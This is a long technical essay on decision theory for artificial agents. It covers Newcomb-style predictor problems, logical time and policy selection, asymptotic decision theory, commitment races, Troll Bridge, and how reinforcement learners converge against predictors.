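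The game also differs from Newcomb's problem in that the predictor gains nothing when the agent two-boxes, while the human keeps the $8 difference between his share and the agent's. An agent that always wrote 5 would get $5 from a human who understood this. But it would get nothing from someone who writes 9 no matter whom he is playing, whereas an agent that simulated him would get $1.

### Could the agent prove the forecast wrong?

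In Drescher's problem, the predictor's forecast is supposed to match the agent's choice, yet the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. These claims are compatible, although some readers have suspected a contradiction. The first is about the choice the agent actually makes, and the second is about one it doesn't make. If the agent is mistaken about anything, it is what would have happened if it had one-boxed.

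The right answer is hard to determine. The agent is a deterministic program that two-boxes, so supposing that it one-boxes means supposing something mathematically false, as if a sum had a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions logical counterfactuals and say that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of them.

Kosoy has a different objection, which concerns Demski's slow predictor that is likely to be right even on the first round. Demski explained that such a predictor could be a logical inductor, which learns from similar problems without anyone having to play them. Kosoy replied that it makes little sense to assume both that the agent is much more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is accurate, because such an agent could calculate the forecast and do the opposite.

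She said on AXRP that nobody can tell you a prediction of what you will do, because you might listen to it and do the opposite. A simple device that hears a forecast and does the opposite will defeat any predictor that has to announce its forecast, however much computing power the predictor has. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the predictor announces nothing, but a fast enough agent can still work out the forecast.

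Demski accepted that the agent could make itself unpredictable in this way, but said it had no particular motive to do so, which means the predictor has no reason to expect it. The payoffs support him. If the box is full, the opposite of the forecast is two-boxing, which the agent would choose anyway. If the box is empty, the opposite is one-boxing, so the agent would have to give up $1,000 just to prove the predictor wrong.

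There might still be a reason to adopt defiance as a policy in advance. The predictor can't forecast a defiant agent correctly, but it might sometimes fill the box. If it does so with probability g, the defiant agent gets g(M + k) on average. If a fair coin decides whether the box is filled, this is $500,500, far more than the $1,000 a predictable two-boxer gets. But a predictable one-boxer gets $1,000,000, and defiance beats that only if g is above about 99.9%. In the proof-based version, the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it fails to find a proof, so g is zero and the defiant agent gets nothing.

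Kosoy is right that nobody can stipulate a predictor's accuracy without saying which agents it faces, because no predictor can be right about an agent that learns the forecast and defies it. In the proof-based version, though, a predictor can be right about a particular agent that has far more computing time than it does, as long as the predictor's axioms are strong enough and the agent always takes the act it can prove pays best. Whether a problem with such a predictor is a fair test of a decision theory is a separate dispute. To get the million, the agent would have to be predictable as a one-boxer, and Demski thinks it could manage this by deciding before it has worked out the forecast.

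## Ways for a stronger agent to remain predictable

Suppose the agent has an hour to think and the predictor has a minute, on equally fast machines. The predictor can't follow the whole hour, but it can follow the beginning. If the agent settles on one-boxing within thirty seconds and never reconsiders, a predictor with its source code has time to work this out and fill the box. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, suggested this in the early discussions of the "agent simulates predictor" problem, but didn't give an algorithm for it.

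An agent with an hour to decide should normally use the full hour. It therefore needs a way to recognise problems where stopping early leads to a better outcome, and it must do so while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

### Learning from smaller problems

In his debate with Kosoy, Demski answers that the agent can practise before it has played at all. He imagines a system that receives the source code of the whole situation, including the predictor, the agent and the rule that turns their outputs into a payoff. The system spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same kind. In each one, it can use the available time as it likes, for example by thinking longer or committing early, and it tries only to get the best score on that problem.

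It could, for example, shrink everything by a factor of 100,000, so that the practice agent has 36 milliseconds and the practice predictor has 0.6 milliseconds. Thirty seconds is enough for about 800 such problems. Practice agents that settle on one-boxing in the first half-millisecond get M. Those that settle on two-boxing by then get k, as do those that keep thinking, because they end up calculating the forecast and taking both boxes. The system can notice this pattern and settle on one-boxing in the real problem with half of the predictor's minute left.

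The agent learned to two-box from random exploration steps because the predictor never foresaw them. In the practice problems, the predictor can see an early decision, so the system learns what happens to agents that predictably one-box. The real predictor can also repeat the practice, since all of it happens in the first thirty seconds.

Demski admits that the system may notice the pattern too late, and that it should then probably two-box. He also accepts that practice does not help against a predictor whose first forecast is fixed or random and which learns only from the choices it later observes. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* raises a more general worry. An agent is part of its world and therefore smaller than it, so it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to run simulations that contain more copies of that world. A smaller version of the problem is feasible to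 simulate, but it has to preserve whatever makes early decisions beneficial in the full version.

### Logical time

Demski introduced the underlying idea a year before that debate, in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). One calculation is later than another in logical time if it depends on the other's result. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real game depends on the imagined one, so it is logically later, even though the imagined game never took place. Demski offers this as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously.

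The slogan in the title means that a player who meets a game only once can still examine smaller versions of it, such as the same game between the same players with less time to think. The player can work out the results of these versions and respond to them as if they were earlier rounds. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner can therefore play tit-for-tat, which normally means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Here, each prisoner instead copies what the other would have done with slightly less time to think.

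Kosoy expects a learner to two-box against a slow predictor that reads source code and ignores past choices, because nothing the learner does on one round affects the next forecast. The case changes if the predictor bases its forecast on what the agent would choose in smaller versions of the problem. It then works much like a predictor that fills the box for agents with a good record, except that the record consists of hypothetical choices, so an agent can have a good one before its first encounter.

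An agent still has to care about its record, and Demski points out that agents based on logical inductors usually don't. They consider only the payoff of the current decision, which lowers even that payoff. The practising system also scores each problem separately. It learns to one-box because the timing of its decision affects the forecast within the same problem.

Treating a single game as repeated makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. According to the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable when players meet often enough, including one in which they nearly always defect. A reader of Demski's post added that two players may imagine different series of smaller games, in which case one player's good record might mean nothing to the other.

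Kosoy objected that an agent needs some real experience to learn the rules of chess. Demski agreed, and claimed only that an agent that already knows the rules can learn to play well by thinking, without playing more real games. Kosoy was also unconvinced that formal logic has anything to do with earning high rewards. She would rather study learning agents that meet in pairs for single games and see each other's source code, since they could learn from experience how to reason about code.

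Kosoy did, however, find a game that behaves much like Demski's logical time and needs no logic. Two players submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code. Both programs must have an answer ready at every moment, because the game can stop at any step. A player could submit a program that starts with "cooperate", simulates the other program, and then switches to whatever answer the other gives. Kosoy observed that two such programs are in equilibrium if the game is likely to run for long enough.

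With Lewis's prizes for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a short calculation, which is not Kosoy's, shows how long that is. Suppose that a copier takes m steps to respond and that the game continues after each step with probability γ. A program that always defects gets M + k if the game stops before the copier responds, and k if it stops later. On average it gets

(1 − γᵐ)M + k,

while two copiers get M each. Defecting is worse if γᵐ > k/M. This is the condition under which an agent should one-box for a predictor that needs m rounds to fill the box, except that γ now measures how long the programs are likely to run.

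### Policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* had already proposed an algorithm that builds an early decision into a logical inductor. The agent has time to run the inductor for n steps and proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the inductor for only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the resulting probabilities to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and gives an action.
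3. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, feeds the new probabilities into the chosen policy, and takes the action that comes out.

After f(n) steps, the agent hasn't worked out the forecast, so its choice of policy is still evidence about the forecast. If the predictor has time to repeat the first three steps, it can respond to the chosen policy. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the best policy is always to one-box. If it fills the box whenever that confidence is at least 95%, the best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time, which keeps the box always full and earns the agent about $1,000,050 on average.

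By the fourth step, the agent can see that the box is full and that two-boxing would pay an extra $1,000. If its policy is to always one-box, it does not use this information.

Exploration no longer misleads the agent either. It depends on a calculation that an inductor run for f(n) steps cannot predict, but *Predictable Exploration*, the forerunner of this proposal, notes that anyone who computes for longer can. The predictor therefore foresees nearly every exploration step and adjusts the box to match, so the agent learns what each policy earns when others expect it.

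Choosing a policy early makes the agent predictable only if the predictor can compute that choice. Suppose the agent has a million steps and the predictor has ten thousand. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent runs the inductor for a thousand steps before it chooses a policy, and the predictor can probably compute its choice. If f(n) is a tenth of n, the agent runs the inductor for 100,000 steps and may have calculated the predictor's forecast before it chooses. In that case, it has the same reason to two-box as an agent without a policy.

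The theory doesn't specify f, which is why Demski calls his proposal a "dirty trick". A slower-growing f covers more problems but leaves the choice of policy to a less informed inductor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a problem in which the agent can take an option worth 5 or one worth 10 and knows the value of a bit b, which the predictor doesn't know. When b = 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. Like counterfactual mugging, this problem rewards a policy that gives up some value in the other branch. Policy selection can find this policy if b takes more than f(n) steps to compute, but not if the agent knows b from the start.

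Demski gives a stranger example, in which the agent's creator ran its program only after checking that it would plant flowers. Planting flowers lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never having existed would. Under policy selection, the agent plants them as long as it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. If its starting axioms already describe it, the agent cannot choose that early, however small f(n) is.

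A reader asked whether the agent could check for such problems at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise them. A later commenter argued that the general problem is unsolvable, because an agent that chooses too early has learned too little and one that chooses too late has learned too much. To know which information to ignore, the agent would need to have already thought about all of it, or to have started with the right beliefs by luck. Adding intermediate stages between the early and late inductors may help in particular cases but doesn't remove this trade-off.

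As the list of policies grows, so does the chance that some policy looks best only because the inductor has overestimated it. Demski's remedy is to lengthen the list slowly enough for a trader in the inductor's market to bet that all the policies near the top are overpriced.

Proof-based agents can't easily use the same method. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic could stop its search long before the predictor's limit. It could then prove that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof of this for the predictor to find, so it would one-box and get the million. But it would stop just as early in every other problem. To stop early only when this helps, it would have to reach a point at which it can prove both that the predictor can still predict its choice and that the predictor makes no false forecasts within its time limit. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, it is very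 unlikely that any such point exists for proof-based agents but quite likely that a similar one exists for logical inductors.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, by contrast, never requires the agent to choose a moment to commit. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 LessWrong post by the user Diffractor, describes an agent with a finite list of models and a finite list of strategies. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. On every turn the agent does three things.

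1. It puts its own algorithm into each model and uses a logical inductor to compare the model's expected payoff with the payoff expected in reality. It drops any model that is off by more than a certain tolerance, which shrinks over time.
2. It estimates how much the best strategy would earn in each remaining model.
3. It picks the model that promises the most and plays the strategy that is best in that model.

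In the true model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's strategy is an input to both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice. "Always one-box" earns M in this model and "always two-box" earns k, so an agent that learns to use the true model will one-box. The agent doesn't need exploration steps, because the model gives a payoff even for strategies the agent never plays.

Because the agent is optimistic, it may favor a false model with a higher predicted payoff than the true one. Suppose the list includes a model in which the box is always full. Under this model, two-boxing yields M + k, and the model matches reality as long as the agent one-boxes. But if the agent regularly acts on it, the predictor comes to expect two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the model fails the comparison with reality. This gives some protection against false models, though Diffractor claims only that the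 agent will one-box if it learns to use the true model.

The list of models has to be finite. Diffractor imagines a button that gives only electric shocks, and an agent with an endless list of models of it. In the first model the button gives one shock and then rewards forever, in the second it gives two shocks and then rewards forever, and so on. After any number of shocks, there is still a model in which the next press brings the first reward, so the optimistic agent never stops pressing. The theory also optimises each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle plans that take several steps, and an agent that follows it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

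The original paper on asymptotic decision theory included a theorem that the agent would eventually do at least as well as every strategy on its list. Diffractor found that the theorem is false and gave a simple counterexample, in which the agent earns 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who copies its probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. Because they tie, the original algorithm mixes them evenly. The opponent then does the same, and they match only half the time. The proof fails because two strategies can have the same payoff and still behave differently. In a second counterexample, a predictor always puts the prize in the box that this particular agent won't take, which raises the question of what counts as a fair problem.

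Diffractor replaced the theorem with a conjecture about a narrower class of models, called regret-free models. Attempts to prove or disprove the conjecture failed, and Diffractor suspected it was false.

Researchers had earlier set the theory aside because they thought an agent using it would crash into a copy of itself in the game of chicken, where each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves. Diffractor showed that their argument was mistaken. If the agent always went straight, it would keep crashing, and the crashes would contradict the model in which its opponent swerves. Under the remaining models in the example, the agent's best choice is to swerve.

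### An easily simulated choice

Alex Mennen proposed that the agent should first look for a choice it can make in a way that is easy to simulate. It estimates what it would earn from one-boxing and from two-boxing, and does so early enough for the predictor to follow. It can't yet prove what the predictor will do, so it relies on probabilities for logical statements. If the agent thinks the predictor will probably foresee its choice, one-boxing has the higher estimate, so the agent takes one box and never runs the predictor's program. Mennen meant this as the simplest algorithm that behaves correctly for good reasons, and did not claim it was general.

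The agent has trouble remaining predictable when it must report the result of simulating the predictor as well as choose boxes, because it can't run the simulation in the time the predictor has. Mennen suggested splitting the output so that the agent could choose the boxes early and produce the simulation later. The agent would then need a way to decide how to split its output, and it would have to trust its later self to simulate the predictor correctly. Mennen had no good answer for another case, where the result of the simulation serves as a key.

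A more serious problem is how the agent estimates the payoff of the act it doesn't take. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will one-box and that the predictor can prove this. If it then supposes that it two-boxes, it may infer that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that the agent will one-box, so the box would be full and two-boxing would appear to pay $1,001,000. Mennen conceded that the algorithm may behave reasonably only when the agent doesn't trust itself too much, and that this limitation would have terrible consequences for sequences of decisions.

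A predictor with very little time may be unable to simulate even an easy choice. On AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many players entered programs that cooperated if they saw a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you" and defected otherwise. Filan said that this doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, but that such simple checks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation. An agent could likewise state its decision to one-box where a predictor with little time will find it. The predictor would still need some assurance that no later line of the agent's program reverses the decision.

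### Running only cheap programs

Kosoy accepted that an agent might decide early in its deliberation, and she described how a learner could discover this from experience. In her version, the agent meets the predictor repeatedly and can run programs on a computer before each choice. At the start of each round, the predictor knows the agent's current state, the rest of its code, and any random bits it will use, and tries to simulate its next choice. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that requires more computation than the predictor can perform. If it fails, the predictor might, for instance, assume that the agent will two-box.

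| | Agent runs only cheap programs | Agent runs an expensive program |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent can learn from this an incomplete model in which the box will be full if the agent takes one box and runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The model doesn't cover other cases, but it guarantees that the agent can get M on every round by meeting these conditions. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, it has no better payoff to aim for, so it converges to one-boxing.

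The agent may also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its state, which amounts to simulating the predictor. In the problems with logical inductors, this knowledge led the agent to two-box. Here it does no harm, because the agent does at least about as well as its best guarantee, which comes from the first model. The second model guarantees only k, because it doesn't specify what state the agent will be in, and in the worst case the forecast is two-boxing.

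The construction requires hypotheses in which running a program can affect the outside world, an effect that learning theorists usually leave out. Kosoy thinks that including such effects is more realistic but admits that it has a drawback, and she would perhaps prefer a prior that favours hypotheses with few of them. The agent also needs enough rounds to learn that thinking less earns more reward. After that, it doesn't need patience to keep one-boxing, because the reward comes in the same round. Demski wanted an agent that could get the first real round right, and Kosoy's learner can do that only if earlier experience has taught it how such predictors work.

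### Committing too early

A Newcomb predictor gains nothing by making the agent two-box, so the agent only has to decide early enough for the predictor to follow its decision, and it can safely use the time before then. When the other player also wants money, the two compete to decide first.

Suppose both players in Slepnev's bargaining game use policy selection, one choosing its policy after a thousand steps and the other after ten thousand. Players in this game get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. The first can commit to writing 9, and the second has time to work this out, so it does best to write 1. The second could reverse the result by choosing after five hundred steps, and the first could respond by choosing even sooner. Researchers call this competition to commit first a commitment race. If both commit to 9 before either has examined the other, they get nothing. Demski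 notes that players in games like chicken also want to be earlier in logical time, whereas players trying to predict each other compete to be later.

Policies can be more flexible than a single number. *Predictable Exploration* considers a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma called NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than it expects the other player to. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate. But a clever opponent can defect against NicerBot until the agent learns to offer a more generous policy.

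Choosing policies in several stages might help against such opponents, since the agent could decide early how to respond to threats and leave the details for later. But there would still be a first stage, and Demski warned against losing everything to "the madness of the early stages". He wanted the agent to make each decision at the earliest stage where it could do so sensibly, but added that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

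### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step. Crossing deliberately is safe. If the agent starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it will cross only when it explores, and each explosion will seem to confirm the belief. Better initial beliefs may not save it, because according to a proof sketch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent can reason its way into refusing:

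1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. The agent will then expect crossing to be bad, so if it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.

A system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement, a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on crosses only when it explores.

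An agent that selects its policy early enough will not have found this proof yet. But f(n) has to keep growing for the agent to keep improving, so the agent will eventually find the proof, whatever f is. Demski said he had not checked the argument in detail. One commenter doubted it and suggested examining an inductor in which a trader that favors crossing starts with 90% of the money. Demski expected that trader to lose everything as soon as the inductor found the proof, but he granted that the argument might fail for an inductor that comes to believe proven statements more gradually.

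## Does trial-and-error learning really lead to one-boxing?

Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement-learning algorithm will come to one-box if it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Bell and colleagues proved that many standard algorithms can't settle on one-boxing. The two positions are compatible because they concern different predictors. Kosoy had in mind a predictor that foresees every choice, including random ones, while Bell and colleagues study one that knows only how likely each choice is.

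### How a value-based learner chooses

Their result is about value-based learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each act will bring in each situation. Newcomb's problem has one situation and two acts, so the table has two numbers.

After each round, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen act a fraction of the way towards the reward it received. If the estimate for one-boxing is 8, the reward is 10 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is 8.2. The estimate for two-boxing stays the same. In problems with several situations, the learner first adds to the reward γ times the best estimate for the situation it reaches next. Nothing in the table represents the predictor or the reason the box was full.

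The learner also needs exploration steps. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the higher estimate except on a small fraction ε of rounds. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is the temperature. If one estimate is 5 higher than the other, a softmax learner chooses that act 73% of the time at τ = 5 and 99.3% of the time at τ = 1. Designers often lower ε or τ over time so that exploration fades.

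### A predictor that foresees each act

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p about the act the learner actually takes, whether that act is habitual or exploratory. The average reward from each act then equals EDT's expected return for it, whatever the learner usually does. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which rewards and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the act. A value-based learner that explores enough will find the better act, so it one-boxes if p is above EDT's threshold.

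Learning to one-box may take a long time when the predictor's accuracy, p, is near the threshold. With the standard prizes and p = 0.51, one-boxing pays $19,000 more on average, but individual rewards typically differ from each act's average by about $500,000. The learner would have to try each act about 5,500 times before the difference was twice its standard error. At p = 0.9, a few tries of each are enough.

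The predictor has to foresee exploratory choices as reliably as habitual ones, which is possible if the learner is a computer program. Programs usually get their random numbers from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called a seed. A predictor with the program and the seed can work out every choice in advance, but without the seed it can work out only the probabilities.

### A predictor that knows only the probabilities

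For the second kind of predictor, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has a set of situations, a set of acts, a rule for what situation comes next, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor γ. But both rules can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the act it takes.

If the prizes are M = 10 and k = 5 and the learner one-boxes with probability q, one-boxing pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10q.

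| Probability of one-boxing (q) | Average reward from one-boxing | Average reward from two-boxing | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 (if tried) | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 (if tried) | 5 | 5 |

A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time will therefore come to estimate that taking one box pays 9 and taking both pays 14. Against a predictor that foresees each act with 90% accuracy, it would estimate 9 for one box and 6 for both. The difference comes from the rounds on which the learner takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees acts has usually left the opaque box empty on those rounds, while one that knows only the learner's probabilities fills it nine times in ten, as on any other round.

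The learner responds to the estimates of 9 and 14 by two-boxing more often. The box is then full less often, so both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher. A softmax learner with a fixed temperature of 5 ends up one-boxing 27% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 it one-boxes less than 1% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, it drifts to always two-boxing and earns 5 a round, although it could earn 10 by always one-boxing.

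Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car experiments by choosing at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving causes fewer accidents but slightly longer journeys, so the car learns to drive carefully. But once cars like it are common, people know they are timid and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears, because the experiment measured how well careful driving works when nobody expects it.

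### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act it chooses has the highest expected reward, given that the learner is following that policy. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every q, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, which rules out always one-boxing and any mixture of the two. For example, a learner known to one-box gets 10 but would get 15 by taking both boxes, while a learner known to two-box gets 5 and would get nothing by one-boxing.

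Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps returning to. They assume that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, which means that its probability of taking an act with the highest estimated value approaches 1. They also assume that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. The standard learning rules meet this second condition when the learner never entirely stops exploring, its step sizes shrink suitably and the rewards vary continuously with the policy.

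A greedy learner that explores less and less often, but never stops, cannot settle on always one-boxing. If it did, its rare experiments with two-boxing would each pay about 15. Its estimate for two-boxing would eventually rise above 10, and it would then take both boxes.

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, but it may be a bad one. Consider a game in which two players who follow the same policy each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, and so is choosing A a third of the time, which gives each player only 2/3 on average. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, but here ratifiability only restricts which policies these learners can settle on.

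The result changes if the learner stops exploring. It then has to meet only the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes are equally good given its policy. Any policy that always takes the same act, including one-boxing, meets this condition. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 20 for each act, replaces it with the act's average reward after trying it, and always takes the act with the higher estimate. It never randomises, so a predictor that knows its policy can predict each choice. The learner tries one-boxing and gets 10, tries two-boxing and gets 5, and one-boxes from then on. It never finds out that two-boxing would pay 15 if the predictor didn't expect it.

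### Learners that never settle

The theorem limits what a learner can settle on, but some learners never settle. A rough calculation, which is not Bell and colleagues', shows how this could happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 keeps a plain average of its rewards from each act and has been one-boxing. When it first explores two-boxing, it almost certainly gets 15, so it switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, and the next two rounds pay 5 each. The average for two-boxing falls to 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

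This keeps happening. For the two-boxing average to stay near 10, the learner must get about as many rewards of 5 as of 15, and it gets a 15 on only about 1% of rounds. It therefore two-boxes on about 2% of rounds and earns nearly 10 a round. The same learner would do much worse if it started out two-boxing, because the box would nearly always be empty when it tried one-boxing.

This is consistent with another of Bell and colleagues' results, which covers learners that face a single situation and whose exploration fades to nothing. If the share of rounds in which such a learner takes each act converges, then all acts with a long-run share above zero must pay equally well when the learner always takes them. Always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, so a learner whose shares converge must eventually take the same act in nearly every round. A learner can one-box in nearly every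 round even though its policy never converges.

In other problems, an ε-greedy learner can't converge from any starting point. Bell and colleagues use the example of Death in Damascus. An agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects the agent to be. He knows the agent's probabilities but not its final choice. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so it can never settle on this policy.

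A softmax learner can mix its choices. To test this, Bell and colleagues changed the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo to 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is worth about 6.7. They simulated softmax learners for 5,000 rounds, setting the temperature on round n to n^(−a). They ran 20,000 simulations for most values of a and 510,000 for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55. A learner that always went to Aleppo would estimate its value at 5, so they counted a run as a success if the final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. The learners reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

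Slow cooling doesn't guarantee convergence. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with probability 1/3. A softmax learner whose policy is close to this mixture tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues also suspect that learners don't converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which loses 3 points a round on average, the worst result of any policy. Always playing rock would draw every round, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01 kept changing their favourite move and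 stayed with each one for longer and longer. Softmax learners also seemed not to converge in five runs, but Bell and colleagues could not prove non-convergence for either kind of learner.

### Foreseen experiments and remembered choices

Most predictors probably fall between foreseeing every act and knowing only the probability of each act. Suppose the predictor foresees the act on a fraction u of rounds and fills the box with probability q on the rest. Whatever the learner's habits, one-boxing then looks better if uM > k, the same condition as for a logical inductor's exploration steps. With prizes of 10 and 5, the predictor would have to foresee more than half of the acts. With the standard prizes, just over one in a thousand is enough, so a predictor that reads the learner's policy and occasionally learns the random seed could turn a two-boxing learner into a one-boxing one.

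A learner can also come to one-box if it notices that its choices affect later predictions. Suppose the predictor watches the learner and fills the box with probability equal to the share of the last 100 rounds in which the learner one-boxed. One-boxing today costs 5 and raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point in each of the next 100 rounds. Those increases are worth 10 in total to a learner that doesn't discount, 6.3 at γ = 0.99 and 4.2 at γ = 0.98. The learner should therefore one-box at γ = 0.99 and two-box at γ = 0.98.

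A learner that stores only one value for each act can't discover this at any γ, because it treats the same future as following both acts. It therefore drifts to two-boxing, as it would if the predictor read its policy directly. To do better, it would need to include its recent choices in its state. Even then, the benefit of one-boxing would be hard to detect, because it adds only 0.1 to the expected reward on each of the next 100 rounds, while rewards vary by several points.

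Another remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of acts. A learner could follow each of several values of q for a while and record its average reward, which would be 10 at q = 1, 7.5 at q = 1/2 and 5 at q = 0. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on such learners by Albert and Heiner (2001) and by Oesterheld (2018), who is one of their own team. These learners converge to the available policy with the highest expected reward by EDT's standard. This is probably what Finnveden meant when he wrote that reinforcement learning without a model leads to EDT's policy. Bell and colleagues think these methods avoid the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical the methods are.

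Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that also compares whole policies, including mixed ones, and it finds the best policy in both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. But the agent started with a description of how the predictor worked, so it didn't have to learn this by trial and error.

### Agents that predict their own behaviour

A value-based learner compares its acts but has no beliefs about what kind of agent it is. A learner with such beliefs could treat each choice as evidence about its own policy, and so about the prediction. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how such an agent could plan over many steps. They found only one natural way to extend CDT but two ways to extend EDT, which differ in whether the agent updates on its next act or on its whole policy.

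*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the act-by-act version with learning. Its agent considers many hypotheses, each describing both the agent's own behaviour and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own acts and its observations, and updates on both after each round. An ordinary Bayesian learner updates its beliefs about its surroundings only on what it observes.

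Meulemans and colleagues use the example of a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If both draw their moves independently from a policy that cooperates with probability c, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2c and defecting has one of 1 + 2c. This is the policy-reading Newcomb problem with M = 2 and k = 1, and a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on defection. Their agent reasons that its copy will choose as it does, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

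The same reasoning can lead to one-boxing against a policy-reading predictor, but only while the agent is unsure of its own policy. Suppose that M = 10 and k = 5, and that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the kind that one-boxes 90% of the time or the kind that one-boxes 10% of the time. The predictor knows which. If the agent takes one box, it becomes 90% confident that it is the first kind, and the chance of a full box is

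0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If it takes both, the chance is 0.18, so one-boxing is worth 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. But if the agent has played long enough to be sure that it is the first kind, it learns nothing new from its next act, and one-boxing is again worth 9 and two-boxing 14. Updating on a whole policy would avoid this, but Meulemans and colleagues leave that approach aside because they find it hard to formalise in their setting.

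The agent's random habits in this example are artificial, since an agent that always takes the act with the highest expected reward doesn't normally randomise. A predictor that knew such an agent's policy would also know its act. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true world, including the agent itself. But this guarantee covers only what actually happens. An agent that always one-boxes never sees what two-boxing would have brought, so it must rely on untested hypotheses. It will keep one-boxing if those hypotheses link two-boxing with an empty box. Likewise, an agent that always two-boxes may go on believing that the box would be empty if it one-boxed.

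Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents therefore approach what they call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best by its own beliefs. Which equilibrium the agent reaches in Newcomb's problem depends on its starting beliefs. They argue that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect other agents to resemble it, because a world in which two agents share a program takes less information to describe than one in which they don't. This would give the agent some reason to expect an accurate forecast from a predictor that runs the agent's program, even before the two had met.

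It is difficult to give an agent hypotheses that include the true world when that world contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a similar agent, proposed by Wyeth and Hutter in 2025, that considers every world in a very broad class of computable worlds. The agent's own behaviour falls outside that class, and the agent fails to learn some sequences of acts and observations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable class exists, but their agents are mathematical ideals that could not run on a real computer.

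## Is two-boxing under steep discounting a preference or a mistake?

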